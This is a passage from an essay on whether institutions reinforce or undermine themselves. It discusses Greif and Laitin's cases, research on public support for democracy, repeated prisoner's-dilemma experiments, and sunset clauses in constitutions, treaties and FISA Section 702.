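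Bates, Greif and colleagues (2000) replied in *The Analytic Narrative Project* that they wanted to do detailed case studies while also using theory and contributing to it. This aim is sensible but does not supply the missing evidence about beliefs. The better defence is that the model has implications historians can check. For example, Genoa joined the First Crusade but not the Second, and sent its fleet to Spain instead. Greif explains that the Manecianos had by then taken over Genoa's possessions in the East, so the Carmadinos, who controlled the consulate, had more to gain in the West. We would not expect this from a story about envy. However, it is better evidence that the clans calculated than that their institution was eroding.

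The economic historian Gregory Clark made a related objection in a 2007 review of Greif's book. Pollock quotes the review at length in *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?* Beliefs and norms decide the outcome in Greif's framework, but nobody can observe them, so the same visible facts are compatible with very different institutions. Greif himself warns in his preface that anyone who can bring in unobservable beliefs at will can explain any outcome, and so explains nothing. He therefore admits only beliefs that would be self-enforcing. This rules out many beliefs, but in the merchants' game, honesty and permanent cheating can both be self-enforcing at the same payoffs.

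### The forecasts for Nigeria and Estonia

Greif and Laitin already knew how Genoa and Venice had turned out, but they also studied two countries whose futures were unknown, Nigeria and Estonia. The institution in these two cases is a cleavage structure, meaning the social divisions, such as class, religion or tribe, that guide people's political choices. Politics in newly independent Nigeria divided mainly along tribal lines, and in Estonia after 1991 it divided Estonians from Russian-speakers.

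Greif and Laitin's quasi-parameter in both countries is ethnic and linguistic fractionalisation. The usual measure is the probability that two residents chosen at random belong to different groups:

**ELF = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),**

where each p is one group's share of the population. A country with two tribes of 55% and 45% scores 0.495, and a country with a hundred equal tribes scores 0.99. The measure looks fixed in any one year, but it changes if people assimilate or leave.

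Greif and Laitin argue that other groups in Nigeria have little reason to assimilate into the Hausa, the largest group, because they do not see the Hausa as having higher status. The federal government also divides oil money among the states, which encourages any group that can call itself distinct to demand its own state. Nigeria had 12 states in 1967 and 36 by 1996. Greif and Laitin expected tribal politics to survive even if the country became unitary or oil became less important.

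Nigeria still has 36 states, and in February 2025 a House of Representatives committee listed requests for 31 more. In the 2023 presidential election Peter Obi, who is Igbo, won overwhelmingly in the five mainly Igbo states of the south-east. He also carried Lagos, in the Yoruba heartland, against a Yoruba former governor of the state, so tribe does not decide every vote. These facts are consistent with the forecast but do not really test it, because Nigeria is still a federation that depends heavily on oil.

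The argument about Nigeria also fits the theory's definitions badly. Greif and Laitin call the tribal division self-reinforcing because fractionalisation will not change. But an unchanging quasi-parameter makes an institution neither stronger nor weaker. They also treat federalism as external to the tribal division, although demands from tribal groups helped triple the number of states. The number of states would have been a better quasi-parameter.

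Estonia is a more useful test because Greif and Laitin expected a change there. When the country became independent in 1991, its citizenship laws left most Russian-speakers, who made up 30% of the population, without a vote in national elections. But Russian-speakers regarded Estonian language and culture highly, and learning Estonian gave them access to citizenship and to European institutions. Greif and Laitin therefore expected young Russian-speakers to learn the language and gradually assimilate. The ethnic division would fade, and a class division might replace it.

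They were largely right about language. In the 2021 census, 67% of residents gave Estonian as their mother tongue and another 17% could speak it, so about half of those with a different mother tongue had learned it. The share of residents without any citizenship has also fallen, from about a third in 1992 to around 5%.

Assimilation in the sense that matters for the theory has hardly begun. Between the 2000 and 2021 censuses, the Estonian share of the population rose from 68% to 69%, and the Russian share fell from 26% to 24%. Fractionalisation was 0.47 in both years. The share of people with Estonian as their mother tongue was also 67% in 2000. Many Russian-speakers have learned Estonian without becoming Estonians or, as far as the census can show, raising their children as Estonians.

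Political opinion also remains divided by language. In surveys for the defence ministry since 2022, about nine in ten Estonian-speakers have supported NATO membership, compared with roughly half or fewer of other residents. For most of this century, a large majority of Russian-speaking voters have backed the Centre Party. It lost ten of its 26 seats in parliament in 2023, but some of its former voters in the mainly Russian-speaking north-east turned to candidates friendlier to Moscow, not to a class-based party. In October 2025 it won nearly half the seats on Tallinn's city council, again with strong support from Russian-speakers.

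A defender of the forecast could reply that Greif and Laitin wrote of the "longer term" and that twenty years is less than a generation. There have also been several shocks since then. In 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, which led to two nights of rioting. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the division more sensitive and brought tens of thousands of refugees to Estonia, which complicates later population figures. Parliament then passed a law to move all schools to teaching in Estonian by 2030. In 2025 it amended the constitution to take the vote in local elections away from Russian and Belarusian citizens immediately, and from stateless residents after that year's elections.

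Some of these events pushed the two groups apart, and the school reform may bring them together. The forecast has no date and no list of events that would excuse its failure, so almost any result will be compatible with it. Supporters of the theory can blame the war if the division persists in 2040, or credit the status of Estonian culture if it has faded, although the school law might explain the change equally well.

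### Testing for erosion

The historical cases raise a similar problem, because historians identify the quasi-parameters after they know the outcome. Greif and Laitin accept that this leaves "a tautological residue" in their models, and they suggest checking the models statistically against other aspects of the same societies.

They propose one such test. If Venice's institutions weakened the clans and Genoa's strengthened them, marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice than in Genoa over time. Marriage records played no part in building the model, so this is a real prediction. Puga and Trefler's marriage data cannot settle it because they cover only Venice and begin in 1400, long after the podestà system had ended.

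Their research also shows why the result would be hard to interpret. Venetian nobles used marriage to raise money for galleys. In 1499 a daughter of Alvise Priuli married into the Pesaro family, and when her husband died she married his brother. By 1504 the two families, with some of their in-laws, controlled all three galleys bound for Flanders. Such marriages may reflect a shared interest in keeping competitors out more than declining clan loyalty. In Genoa, the della Volta family married into both of the main rival clans, and Greif thinks this helped to keep the peace between them after 1154. Marriages between clans can therefore be common because the clans are dangerous. A researcher would also have to allow for the number and size of the clans, since members of a small clan will mostly marry outsiders even if they ignore clan when choosing a spouse.

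Later writers have tried to classify the sources of change more carefully. In *Putting Path Dependence in Its Place* (2015), Thomas Rixen and Lora Viola argued that scholars had stretched the idea of path dependence too far, and that it should be reserved for institutions that persist because of their own increasing returns rather than for outside reasons. Gerschewski's distinction between the source of a change and its speed is useful for Venice, where growing trade was a slow pressure that came mostly from outside. Genoa in 1164 is harder to place, because the break was sudden and had both internal and outside causes.

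The two explanations predict different responses to shocks of the same size. If Greif and Laitin are right, the same shock should destroy badly eroded institutions and spare the others, whereas if shocks alone explain collapse, prior erosion should make no difference. To test this, a researcher would have to say in advance which quasi-parameter matters and in which direction it should move, and then measure it in records from before the crisis. The sample would also have to include institutions that survived, because a researcher who studies only collapses will always find something that was getting worse.

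Medieval Italy may offer such a test. Barbarossa threatened many northern cities in the 1150s, including Genoa, and the danger later receded for all of them. A historian could use tax records, contracts and surviving towers to estimate how much richer and better armed each city's clans had become in the meantime, and only then check which cities fell into civil war. Because the cities faced much the same threat, Barbarossa's movements cannot explain why some had civil wars and others did not. If wealth and towers could not explain it either, the case for erosion in Genoa would look much weaker.

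## Whether working democracies breed their own support

Public support is a plausible quasi-parameter for democracy. It usually changes slowly, living in a democracy may raise or lower it, and a president who wants to cancel an election has to consider how many people would resist. It is also much easier to study than support for the podestà in medieval Genoa, which historians have to guess at because there were no opinion polls. Since the 1990s, researchers in more than a hundred countries have asked people whether they want a democratic system or would rather have a strong leader or the army in charge.

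The surveys bear on whether an institution that is working normally strengthens or weakens itself, a question on which Pierson disagreed with Greif and Laitin. Two teams of economists have found that people support democracy more the longer they have lived under it. According to a rival account, support drops when a country becomes more democratic and rises when democracy is under attack.

### Counting years under democracy

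In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2024) used surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries. Their main index, which covers 343,115 people in 107 countries, combines opinions of four ways to run a country: democracy, a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, army rule, and decisions by experts instead of the government. For each person, they counted the years since age six in which the country had been a democracy.

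Argentina returned to democracy in 1983 and Chile in 1990. People interviewed in 2010 would have had these numbers of democratic years, counting the year of the transition:

| | Born in 1970 | Born in 1990 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Argentina** | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| **Chile** | 21 | 15 | 6 |

If living in a democracy builds support for it, older people's support relative to younger people's should be higher in Argentina than in Chile. Measuring the gap between the age groups within each country removes the effect of anything that influenced all Argentines or all Chileans in 2010, such as a popular president. Comparing the two gaps then removes any general tendency of 40-year-olds to think differently from 20-year-olds.

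Acemoglu and colleagues make many such comparisons at once. Their basic analysis controls for lasting differences between countries and for differences between ages, birth years and survey years. A stricter version also controls for anything that affected a whole country in a given year, and the results are similar.

They estimate that ten more years of democracy raise a person's support by about 4% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. This effect is small. If the answers followed a bell curve, ten years would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and fifty years to about the 58th. People who had finished secondary school were about 20% of a standard deviation more supportive than those who had not, so the estimated effect of ten years of democracy is about a fifth of that gap.

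Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2015), in *On the endogeneity of political preferences*, had already found an effect in the same direction. They used 380,000 observations from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013 to compare people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. About 8.5 more years of democracy made as much difference to support as having secondary rather than primary education. Relative to education, this effect is almost six times as large as the later estimate. The comparison is rough, because the two studies group people by education differently and may control for different things.

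The two studies also disagree about dictatorships, but only over whether a successful autocracy gains more support than a failing one. According to *Love for democracy takes time*, Goethe University Frankfurt's announcement of the 2015 study, people get used to dictatorships too. Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that autocracies win support by performing well. But among people of the same age, those with more years of democracy have had fewer of autocracy, so the finding that democracy wins people over is hard to tell apart from the finding that autocracy turns them against democracy.

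### Good years and bad years

Acemoglu and colleagues then divided each person's years under democracy into successful and unsuccessful ones, using four definitions of success. The table shows how many standard deviations support changes when each kind of exposure rises by one standard deviation, compared with years under a successful autocracy. Standard errors are in brackets. An estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

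| What makes a year successful | Successful democracy | Unsuccessful democracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic growth above roughly the worst quarter of years** | 0.069 (0.020) | −0.031 (0.021) |
| **Corruption below the median** | 0.096 (0.022) | −0.021 (0.032) |
| **No armed conflict inside the country** | 0.086 (0.020) | 0.033 (0.022) |
| **Public spending not unusually low** | 0.136 (0.030) | 0.019 (0.010) |

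Ten more years of living in a successful democracy raise support for democracy by between 4% and 8% of a standard deviation, depending on how success is defined. Successful years account for nearly all of the effect of living in a democracy on support.

Democracy therefore strengthens itself only when it performs well. The data do not establish that a democracy that performs badly loses support by the same process. For economic growth, the estimated effect of bad years on support is negative, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.01. Bad years may reduce support as much as good years raise it, or they may not reduce it at all. If they don't, a stagnating democracy fails to build the support that might help it survive a later crisis, but it does not undermine itself.

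The contrast is also weaker in other surveys. In Asia and Latin America, people who had lived longer in relatively corrupt democracies were more supportive of democracy on seven of eight questions, but the increase was always smaller than in cleaner democracies.

If people learned about democracy by the laws of probability, bad years should lower their support for it, and each additional year should matter less to someone who has already seen many. Acemoglu and colleagues found neither pattern and think people use simpler rules of thumb. For example, voters may blame a recession on the current government, which they can vote out, but credit a long period of prosperity to democracy itself.

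### Is it really democracy?

Something else could make a country democratic and also change its people's opinions. Acemoglu and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Democracy in the ten years before a generation was born did not predict its members' support for democracy, as it might have if that generation was already becoming more favourable for other reasons. A general liberalisation of society might also have changed people's attitudes to their neighbours and families, but these had almost no relation to years under democracy.

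Because democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, they also predicted each person's number of democratic years from what happened in nearby countries with a similar political history, and got similar results. This method works only if events in those countries affect people's opinions solely by changing their own country's regime. That is doubtful in a case like 1989, when millions of East Europeans watched on television as their neighbours' governments fell.

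Another comparison covered immigrants to 17 West European democracies, who had arrived with different amounts of experience of democracy. The results were in the same direction but less precise, and only about half of the estimates for successful democracy were statistically significant. People who emigrate may also differ politically from those who stay.

None of these checks shows that democracy caused the success. Chile's economy benefited in the 2000s from high copper prices, which were largely due to Chinese demand. If Chileans credited democracy, their support rose partly because of an outside event. The process is endogenous only to the extent that democracy itself causes the success. Some evidence suggests it does. Acemoglu and three co-authors estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run.

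Democracy reinforces itself only if the support it creates also helps it survive. Acemoglu and colleagues found that in countries with a long history of democracy, recessions were less likely to lead to coups where average support was higher. The result for armed conflict was too imprecise to rule out chance. They call this evidence suggestive. One clear weakness is that the economic and political records go back to the nineteenth century but the surveys only to the 1990s, so a country may have high support today because it avoided coups in the past. They tried to reduce this problem by removing the effect of people's own experience of democracy from the measure of support, but this does not remove what earlier generations passed on.

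### Opinion as a thermostat

Political scientists call public opinion "thermostatic" when it moves against the direction of policy, much as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm. For example, when a government spends more, fewer voters want further increases, and when it cuts spending, more voters want increases.

Claassen (2023), in *In the Mood for Democracy?*, applied this idea to democracy itself, correcting two data errors in an article from 2020. The analysis combines 52 survey questions from 14 research projects into yearly estimates of support in 135 countries, over periods of up to 30 years. Leaving out past support, income and corruption, the equation is

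change in support = β₁ × (change in democracy this year) + β₂ × (level of democracy last year).

If opinion works like a thermostat, β₁ should be negative. If people gradually learn to value democracy, β₂ should be positive.

In the corrected results, β₁ is −0.061, with a standard error of 0.024. When a country's democracy score rises by one standard deviation, support immediately falls by about 6% of a standard deviation. The total fall reaches about 9% over the next few years, and support takes roughly a decade to recover. These percentages refer to differences between countries and years, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues measured differences between individuals, so the two effect sizes are not comparable.

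Claassen found that support for democracy falls after courts and parliaments grow stronger and protection of individual and minority rights improves, but not after elections improve. This makes the fall less strange, because many people like majority rule but resent it when a judge overturns a popular decision or a law protects a group they dislike.

If public opinion works like a thermostat, expanding democracy would weaken support for expanding it further, but people would rally to defend democracy when a leader began to dismantle it. Democracy would therefore tend to drift back towards the level its citizens want rather than destroy itself, and a would-be autocrat would meet more resistance with each step.

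Evidence for the learning effect, β₂, was weak. The effect was positive in one version of the model but disappeared when Claassen controlled for corruption. This may be weaker evidence against learning than it seems. If democracies win support partly by being less corrupt, as Acemoglu and colleagues' results suggest, then controlling for corruption excludes from the estimate one way democracy builds support.

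The two studies even disagree about whether support for democracy rose or fell in Venezuela. Claassen found that it rose as Hugo Chávez, elected president in 1998, weakened the country's democratic institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Venezuela as a case where democracy collapsed and support declined. The two studies used different sets of surveys, so part of the dispute is about how to measure support.

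### How measurement error changes the result

Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, objected that Claassen had treated estimates of support as if they were exact. Few countries hold a suitable survey every year, and the questions vary, so researchers have to fill the gaps with a statistical model, which gives a range of likely values for each year. If the model puts support at 50% one year and 49% the next, but either figure could easily be two points out, a researcher who uses only the midpoints will record a fall even though support may have risen.

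Tai and colleagues drew possible values from these ranges, repeated Claassen's analysis many times and combined the results. They treated the democracy and corruption scores the same way. The thermostat effect was no longer statistically significant, and remained so when they added about a third more survey data. Another of Claassen's findings from 2020, that public support helps democracy last, also disappeared.

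Both sides have since corrected their data. In 2023, Claassen fixed errors that Hu, Tai and Solt had found. The correction barely changed the results and did not address the objection about uncertainty. Tai, Hu and Solt (2024) removed 19 surveys that had sampled too many city-dwellers, changed how they treated people who did not answer, and fixed a problem with survey weights. Their conclusion stayed the same.

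Their result means the thermostat effect is unproven, but it may still exist. Their method may also be somewhat too strict. The model that produces the ranges of support does not account for whether a country has just become more or less democratic, so random draws from those ranges will tend to obscure a real connection between support and changes in democracy.

Hu, Tai and Solt (2024) raised a different problem in *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change*. Researchers have to decide whether someone who calls democracy "fairly good" supports it, and how to treat people who refuse to answer. Those people may be afraid to admit to democratic views in a dictatorship, or to undemocratic ones in a democracy. Hu and colleagues tried four reasonable ways of sorting the answers and four ways of treating missing ones. More democracy led to significantly higher support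 within three decades in 11 of the 16 combinations, and none showed a significant decline.

This evidence for learning may be weaker than it looks. One of the 16 combinations reproduces Claassen's original result exactly, so the exercise seems to use the same midpoints that Tai and colleagues had objected to two years earlier. If accounting for uncertainty can make the thermostat effect disappear, it might do the same to some of these 11 results.

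The study by Acemoglu and colleagues is less open to this criticism because it uses individual answers and doesn't need to estimate support in years without a survey. But all of these studies depend on what people mean when they say they support democracy. In an experiment published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik showed Americans pairs of imaginary candidates and estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would abandon their preferred candidate for behaving undemocratically. People who tell a survey they support democracy may not defend it when that means voting for the other party.

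### Where democracy has weakened

Recent surveys in countries where democracy is under strain do not settle whether working democracies breed their own support. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that a median of 64% of adults in 12 high-income countries were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, whereas opinion had been evenly split in 2017. But people can be dissatisfied without wanting another system, and those who value democracy highly may be the most dissatisfied when it deteriorates.

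In Bright Line Watch's regular surveys of American political scientists, the average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. That summer, Gallup and the Kettering Foundation surveyed more than 20,000 Americans. About two thirds called democracy the best form of government, but only about a quarter thought it was performing well in the United States. That level of support is consistent with people rallying to a threatened democracy, but also with decades of experience having made support hard to shift. The survey was the first in a series, so it cannot show whether support had recently risen.

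Evidence from Africa fits the thermostat less well. Afrobarometer, a survey network that covers the continent, reported in 2024 that support for democracy had fallen by seven points over a decade across 30 countries. It fell by 23 points in Mali, where the army seized power in 2020 and again in 2021. If support worked like a thermostat, the coups should have raised it. However, Malians may have been careful about what they told interviewers under military rule, and a long war against jihadist groups had given them other reasons to lose faith in elected governments.

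Support for democracy fell by 29 points in South Africa, which has held free elections since 1994 but has had years of weak growth, power cuts and corruption scandals. This looks like a democracy losing support because it performed poorly. Acemoglu and colleagues' worldwide averages could neither establish nor rule out such a case. But across Africa, Afrobarometer found that declines in support were linked to worsening elections and corruption, not to the economy.

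### Which findings can both be true

Public support for democracy can react like a thermostat, falling when democracy increases, and still grow as people learn to value democracy, if the two effects operate at different speeds. A new constitutional court might annoy people for a few years, while their children grow up taking it for granted. Claassen's results are consistent with support falling and then slowly recovering.

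The studies' designs also help explain why their findings differ. When Acemoglu and colleagues, or Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, compare people in the same country and year, they remove any change in opinion that affects all ages equally, as a thermostat effect would. Their comparisons could therefore find learning even if support had fallen sharply across the country. Claassen's national averages can show a sudden change of mood, but they are poorly suited to finding small differences between people who grew up under different regimes.

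Other results are harder to reconcile. Venezuelan support for democracy rises in one result and falls in another over the same years, and both can be right only if the surveys measured different things. The loop depends on support protecting democracy, which Acemoglu and colleagues find in their data but Tai and colleagues do not in their re-analysis.

Better evidence would come from interviewing the same people every year, starting before a country's institutions change. If opinion works like a thermostat, support for democracy should fall among all age groups within a year or two of a reform that strengthens the courts, and rise just as quickly if a government weakens them. If people learn from experience, support should grow gradually among those who live under the reformed system. The interviewers should also ask people to choose between democracy and something else they want, such as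 a victory for their own party.

Researchers could test whether poor performance undermines democracy by tracking public support for it in democracies that export different goods. A fall in the world price of copper hurts copper exporters whatever the quality of their institutions. If support falls in copper exporters but not in otherwise similar democracies, people are blaming democracy for bad luck. If it falls only in exporters whose governments handle the shock badly, the evidence is stronger that democracy is undermining itself.

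## Known end dates, sunset clauses and planned revision

Many treaties and laws have a written end date, and few collapse as soon as they take effect, even though cooperation should break down when everyone knows which round will be the last. The same reasoning explains why the merchants Greif and Laitin describe stopped dealing honestly once they learned that their returns were falling towards zero.

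### Experiments with a known last round

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a new one at New York University. Pairs of students played the merchants' game for a fixed number of rounds, which they knew in advance, then changed partners and started again, playing 20 or 30 games in all. The games lasted four rounds for some students and eight for others, and some students faced a much stronger temptation to cheat.

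Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games. Embrey and colleagues thought that a player's first move would depend on how much trust the game required. Suppose a player is choosing between cheating throughout and cooperating until the partner cheats. If the partner also cooperates until cheated, cooperation earns b in each of the H rounds, while cheating earns b + e once. If the partner always cheats, cooperation loses k once and cheating earns nothing. Let p be the probability that the partner is the cooperative kind. The two plans are equally good when

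pHb − (1 − p)k = p(b + e),

which gives

**p = k/[(H − 1)b + k − e].**

A player who thinks a cooperative partner is likelier than this should start by cooperating. More rounds lower the threshold, because there is more honest trade to gain and still only one round in which to be cheated. With b set to 1, the four versions of the game looked like this:

| Game | e | k | Trust needed (p) | Cooperation in the first round |
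|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong temptation, 4 rounds** | 2.5 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Fell quickly to about 20% |
| **Strong temptation, 8 rounds** | 2.5 | 2.83 | 0.39 | Mostly 40–60% |
| **Weak temptation, 4 rounds** | 1 | 1.42 | 0.41 | Mostly 40–60% |
| **Weak temptation, 8 rounds** | 1 | 1.42 | 0.19 | Rose to almost 90% |

People playing games with a fixed number of rounds seem to have responded mainly to what the relationship was worth compared with the risk of being cheated. First-round cooperation was statistically indistinguishable between the eight-round game with strong temptation and the four-round game with weak temptation, where cooperating takes about the same amount of trust. If people cooperated in long games because they cannot reason backwards through many rounds, which is a common explanation, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation.

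Cooperation did unravel, but slowly. In the eight-round game with weak temptation, among pairs who got past the first round, cooperation most often broke down near the end, and the breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten games they played. Beginners also kept switching between cooperating and cheating, and as they learned to stop, cooperation in the early rounds rose. These two kinds of learning have opposite effects on cooperation, which helps explain why earlier experimenters disagreed about whether experience destroys it.

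To see what would happen with more practice, Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned, then simulated much longer sessions. Some cooperation survived 1,000 games in the version most favourable to it, but it was still declining. In the other three versions it soon fell below 10%. Governments rarely go through the same agreement even thirty times, so they are more like the beginners in this respect, though their lawyers can tell them how similar agreements ended.

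*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers a theory in which cooperation can survive a known last round. Each player chooses how reliably to follow a plan throughout the game, and cannot decide to cheat only at the end. A lapse is then equally likely in any round, and on average it costs half of the other H − 1 rounds of honest trade. Full cooperation is stable if this loss is at least as large as the gain from cheating, or

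**(H − 1)b ≥ 2e.**

Of the four games in the table, only the four-round game with strong temptation fails this test, and it is also the one where first-round cooperation collapsed. But the theory also predicts that people will cooperate in the last round, which the students seldom did, especially after the first ten games.

In an experiment published in 2005, Pedro Dal Bó found that players cooperated more when chance decided whether a game would continue than when the game had a fixed length, even though both kinds of game had the same average length. This supports Greif's view that an institution can be much more stable if nobody knows when it will end.

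### Experiments in which payoffs change

The model of erosion has no end date set in advance, and the merchants' own conduct changes the value of later trade. *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2019) reports an experiment on whether people take such effects into account. In one version, the players' choices determined which payoffs they would face next, while in the others chance alone determined the payoffs.

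An example with invented numbers shows why this should matter. Suppose honest trade pays 1 in a poor market and 3 in a rich one, cheating adds 7 in either, and δ is 0.75. Two merchants start in the poor market. If honest trade moves them to the rich market and keeps them there, honesty is worth 1 + 0.75 × 3/0.25 = 10, compared with 8 for cheating once and getting nothing afterwards. If a coin toss picks the market each round instead, future honest trade pays an average of 2 a round, so honesty is worth only 1 + 0.75 × 2/0.25 = 7, and the merchants cheat. The two cases differ only in the rule for moving between markets.

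Vespa and Wilson found that participants readily took the rule into account, much as theory predicts for people who reward and punish past conduct. In a companion paper, *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games* (2017), they found that people in such games tend to cooperate as long as others do. This fits Greif and Laitin's claim that merchants are more willing to be honest when they know their trade will become more valuable. But participants in a laboratory know the rule, and Greif and Laitin assume that people outside the laboratory usually do not. The experiments cannot show how often those people learn it.

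### Why an expiry date is not erosion

A law that ends on its expiry date has not necessarily undermined itself. With planned revision, people decide in advance when they will reconsider a rule, whatever its effects. The increase in American health insurance subsidies, for example, ended on its expiry date while most adults still wanted it. A rule undermines itself when its own effects weaken it, whether or not anyone intended that. The Medicare expansion of 1988 had no expiry date and lost support because of its own charges.

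Planned revision and self-undermining can combine. A scheduled review may be the first time anyone looks closely at an institution that has been weakening for years. The prospect of review may also change the institution, because people who expect a fight over renewal start to organise for it.

An end date is also less final than the last round of an experiment, since the parties may renew. Suppose the merchants' contract ends after this round and, if both have been honest, they will renew it for good with probability r. Honesty is then worth b + rδb/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth b + e, so honesty is at least as good when

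**r ≥ e(1 − δ)/(δb).**

When δ is 0.8 and honest trade pays 3, a renewal chance of about 8% is enough to keep the merchants honest if cheating adds 1. If cheating adds 9, they need a chance of 75%. The prospect of renewal gives them a reason to behave only if they expect renewal to depend on good conduct.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and every law should expire after nineteen years. He reasoned that a living generation could bind only itself, and he calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2025) reprints parts of the exchange with James Madison that followed.

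Jefferson expected the objection that a new generation could repeal any law it disliked. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation made repeal difficult, so a law with an end date was "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". Under his plan, a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, would have to build a majority.

Madison replied that a government which lapsed so often would lose the respect that comes with age and might leave a gap in authority. He added that some debts, such as those from a war of independence, also benefited later generations. And because most property rights depend on laws, he expected violent struggles near each expiry date between people who wanted to renew the old rules and those who wanted to redraw them.

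No country adopted Jefferson's plan, but constitutions last about as long as he wanted. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. The paper estimates that more than half of constitutions last less than twenty years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of nineteen years.

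Most of these constitutions ended without the calm review by each generation that Jefferson had in mind. About half of the replacement constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime. Elkins and colleagues trace many replacements to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows, often during a crisis. In Brazil, the constitution would have prevented Getúlio Vargas's re-election in 1938. He declared it void in 1937 and issued another.

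Researchers have found that three features of a constitution prolong its life. The first is inclusion. When many groups or the public take part in writing or approving a constitution, more people recognise violations and are willing to resist them. The second is flexibility, which allows a leader who wants a change to amend the document instead of discarding it. The third is specificity, or detail.

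The finding about flexibility depends partly on how Elkins and colleagues define replacement. They count a change as an amendment if it follows the constitution's own procedure and as a replacement if it does not. South Korea has rewritten its constitution thoroughly by amendment, so the old constitution counts as having survived each time. Such cases seem to be unusual, though. Constitutions correlated at 0.98 with their earlier versions on 92 features of the texts after a year of amendments, but new constitutions correlated at only 0.53 with the ones they replaced. The finding about inclusion is harder to interpret, because countries whose factions can agree on a text may be less prone to crises anyway.

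### Treaties with a time limit

Governments often choose a time limit because they do not know how a treaty will work out. In a 2001 article, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled this choice as a trade-off. A short treaty lets governments learn who gains and then renegotiate, but renegotiation is burdensome and helps little if they cannot tell whether the treaty or something else caused the results. In 2005 she tested related ideas on a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations, and found that governments were more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they were more uncertain about its benefits.

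One of her main examples is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. West Germany and Italy worried that the treaty would put their civilian nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and did not want to commit themselves permanently. It therefore required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it for a fixed time or indefinitely. By 1995 those worries had mostly faded, and the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, countries without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East, but they gave up the chance to use another expiry date to press for disarmament.

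Renegotiation is harder when the parties are dividing a fixed amount. From 1962, coffee-producing and coffee-consuming countries used export quotas to keep prices up, under a series of agreements that each lasted a few years. When each agreement expired, they could adjust the quotas as some producers grew and others declined. But in 1989, with another agreement about to end, they could not agree on new shares. They suspended the quotas that July, and the price of coffee fell steeply.

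The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, though it is often said to have had a thirty-year limit. It came into force in June 1961, reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and froze the territorial claims of seven countries. After thirty years, any consultative party (a country with a vote at the treaty's regular meetings) could call a conference to review it. A majority of all parties at the conference, including a majority of the consultative parties, could propose an amendment, but all the consultative parties would have to ratify it. If the amendment had not come into force within two years, any party could give notice to withdraw, which would take effect two years later.

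No country called a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty in 1991, when the treaty first allowed one, and none has since. A review could have reopened the territorial claims, and a failed amendment would have allowed any party to withdraw. Governments seem to have avoided a review because of these risks, although some may simply have been satisfied with the treaty.

In October 1991 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty signed an environmental protocol that banned mining, a large change they made without calling a review conference. They had agreed on rules for mining in 1988, but Australia and France then refused to ratify them. The failure of those rules seems to have mattered more than the treaty's thirty-year review date, though some governments may have wanted to settle the question before anyone could demand a review. The protocol has its own review provision, which any consultative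 party can use from 2048.

### Section 702

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had one since Congress passed it in 2008. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without individual warrants. The collection includes messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search it for information about Americans. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant for those searches.

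| Date | Extension | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2012** | Five years | None |
| **January 2018** | Almost six years | A court order for some FBI searches in criminal cases |
| **December 2023** | Four months | None |
| **April 2024** | Two years | New limits on FBI searches, and other changes |
| **April 2026** | Ten days, then about six weeks | None |
| **June 2026** | None | The law lapsed |

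Congress has generally used renewals of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, by the count in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives that year in a 212–212 tie.

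The deadline may have changed the FBI's behaviour before it led to a change in the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law codified approval procedures that the FBI already used, so it does not explain all of the fall. The FBI had reason to improve its record before a vote on renewal, but it had also faced criticism from the court that supervises the programme.

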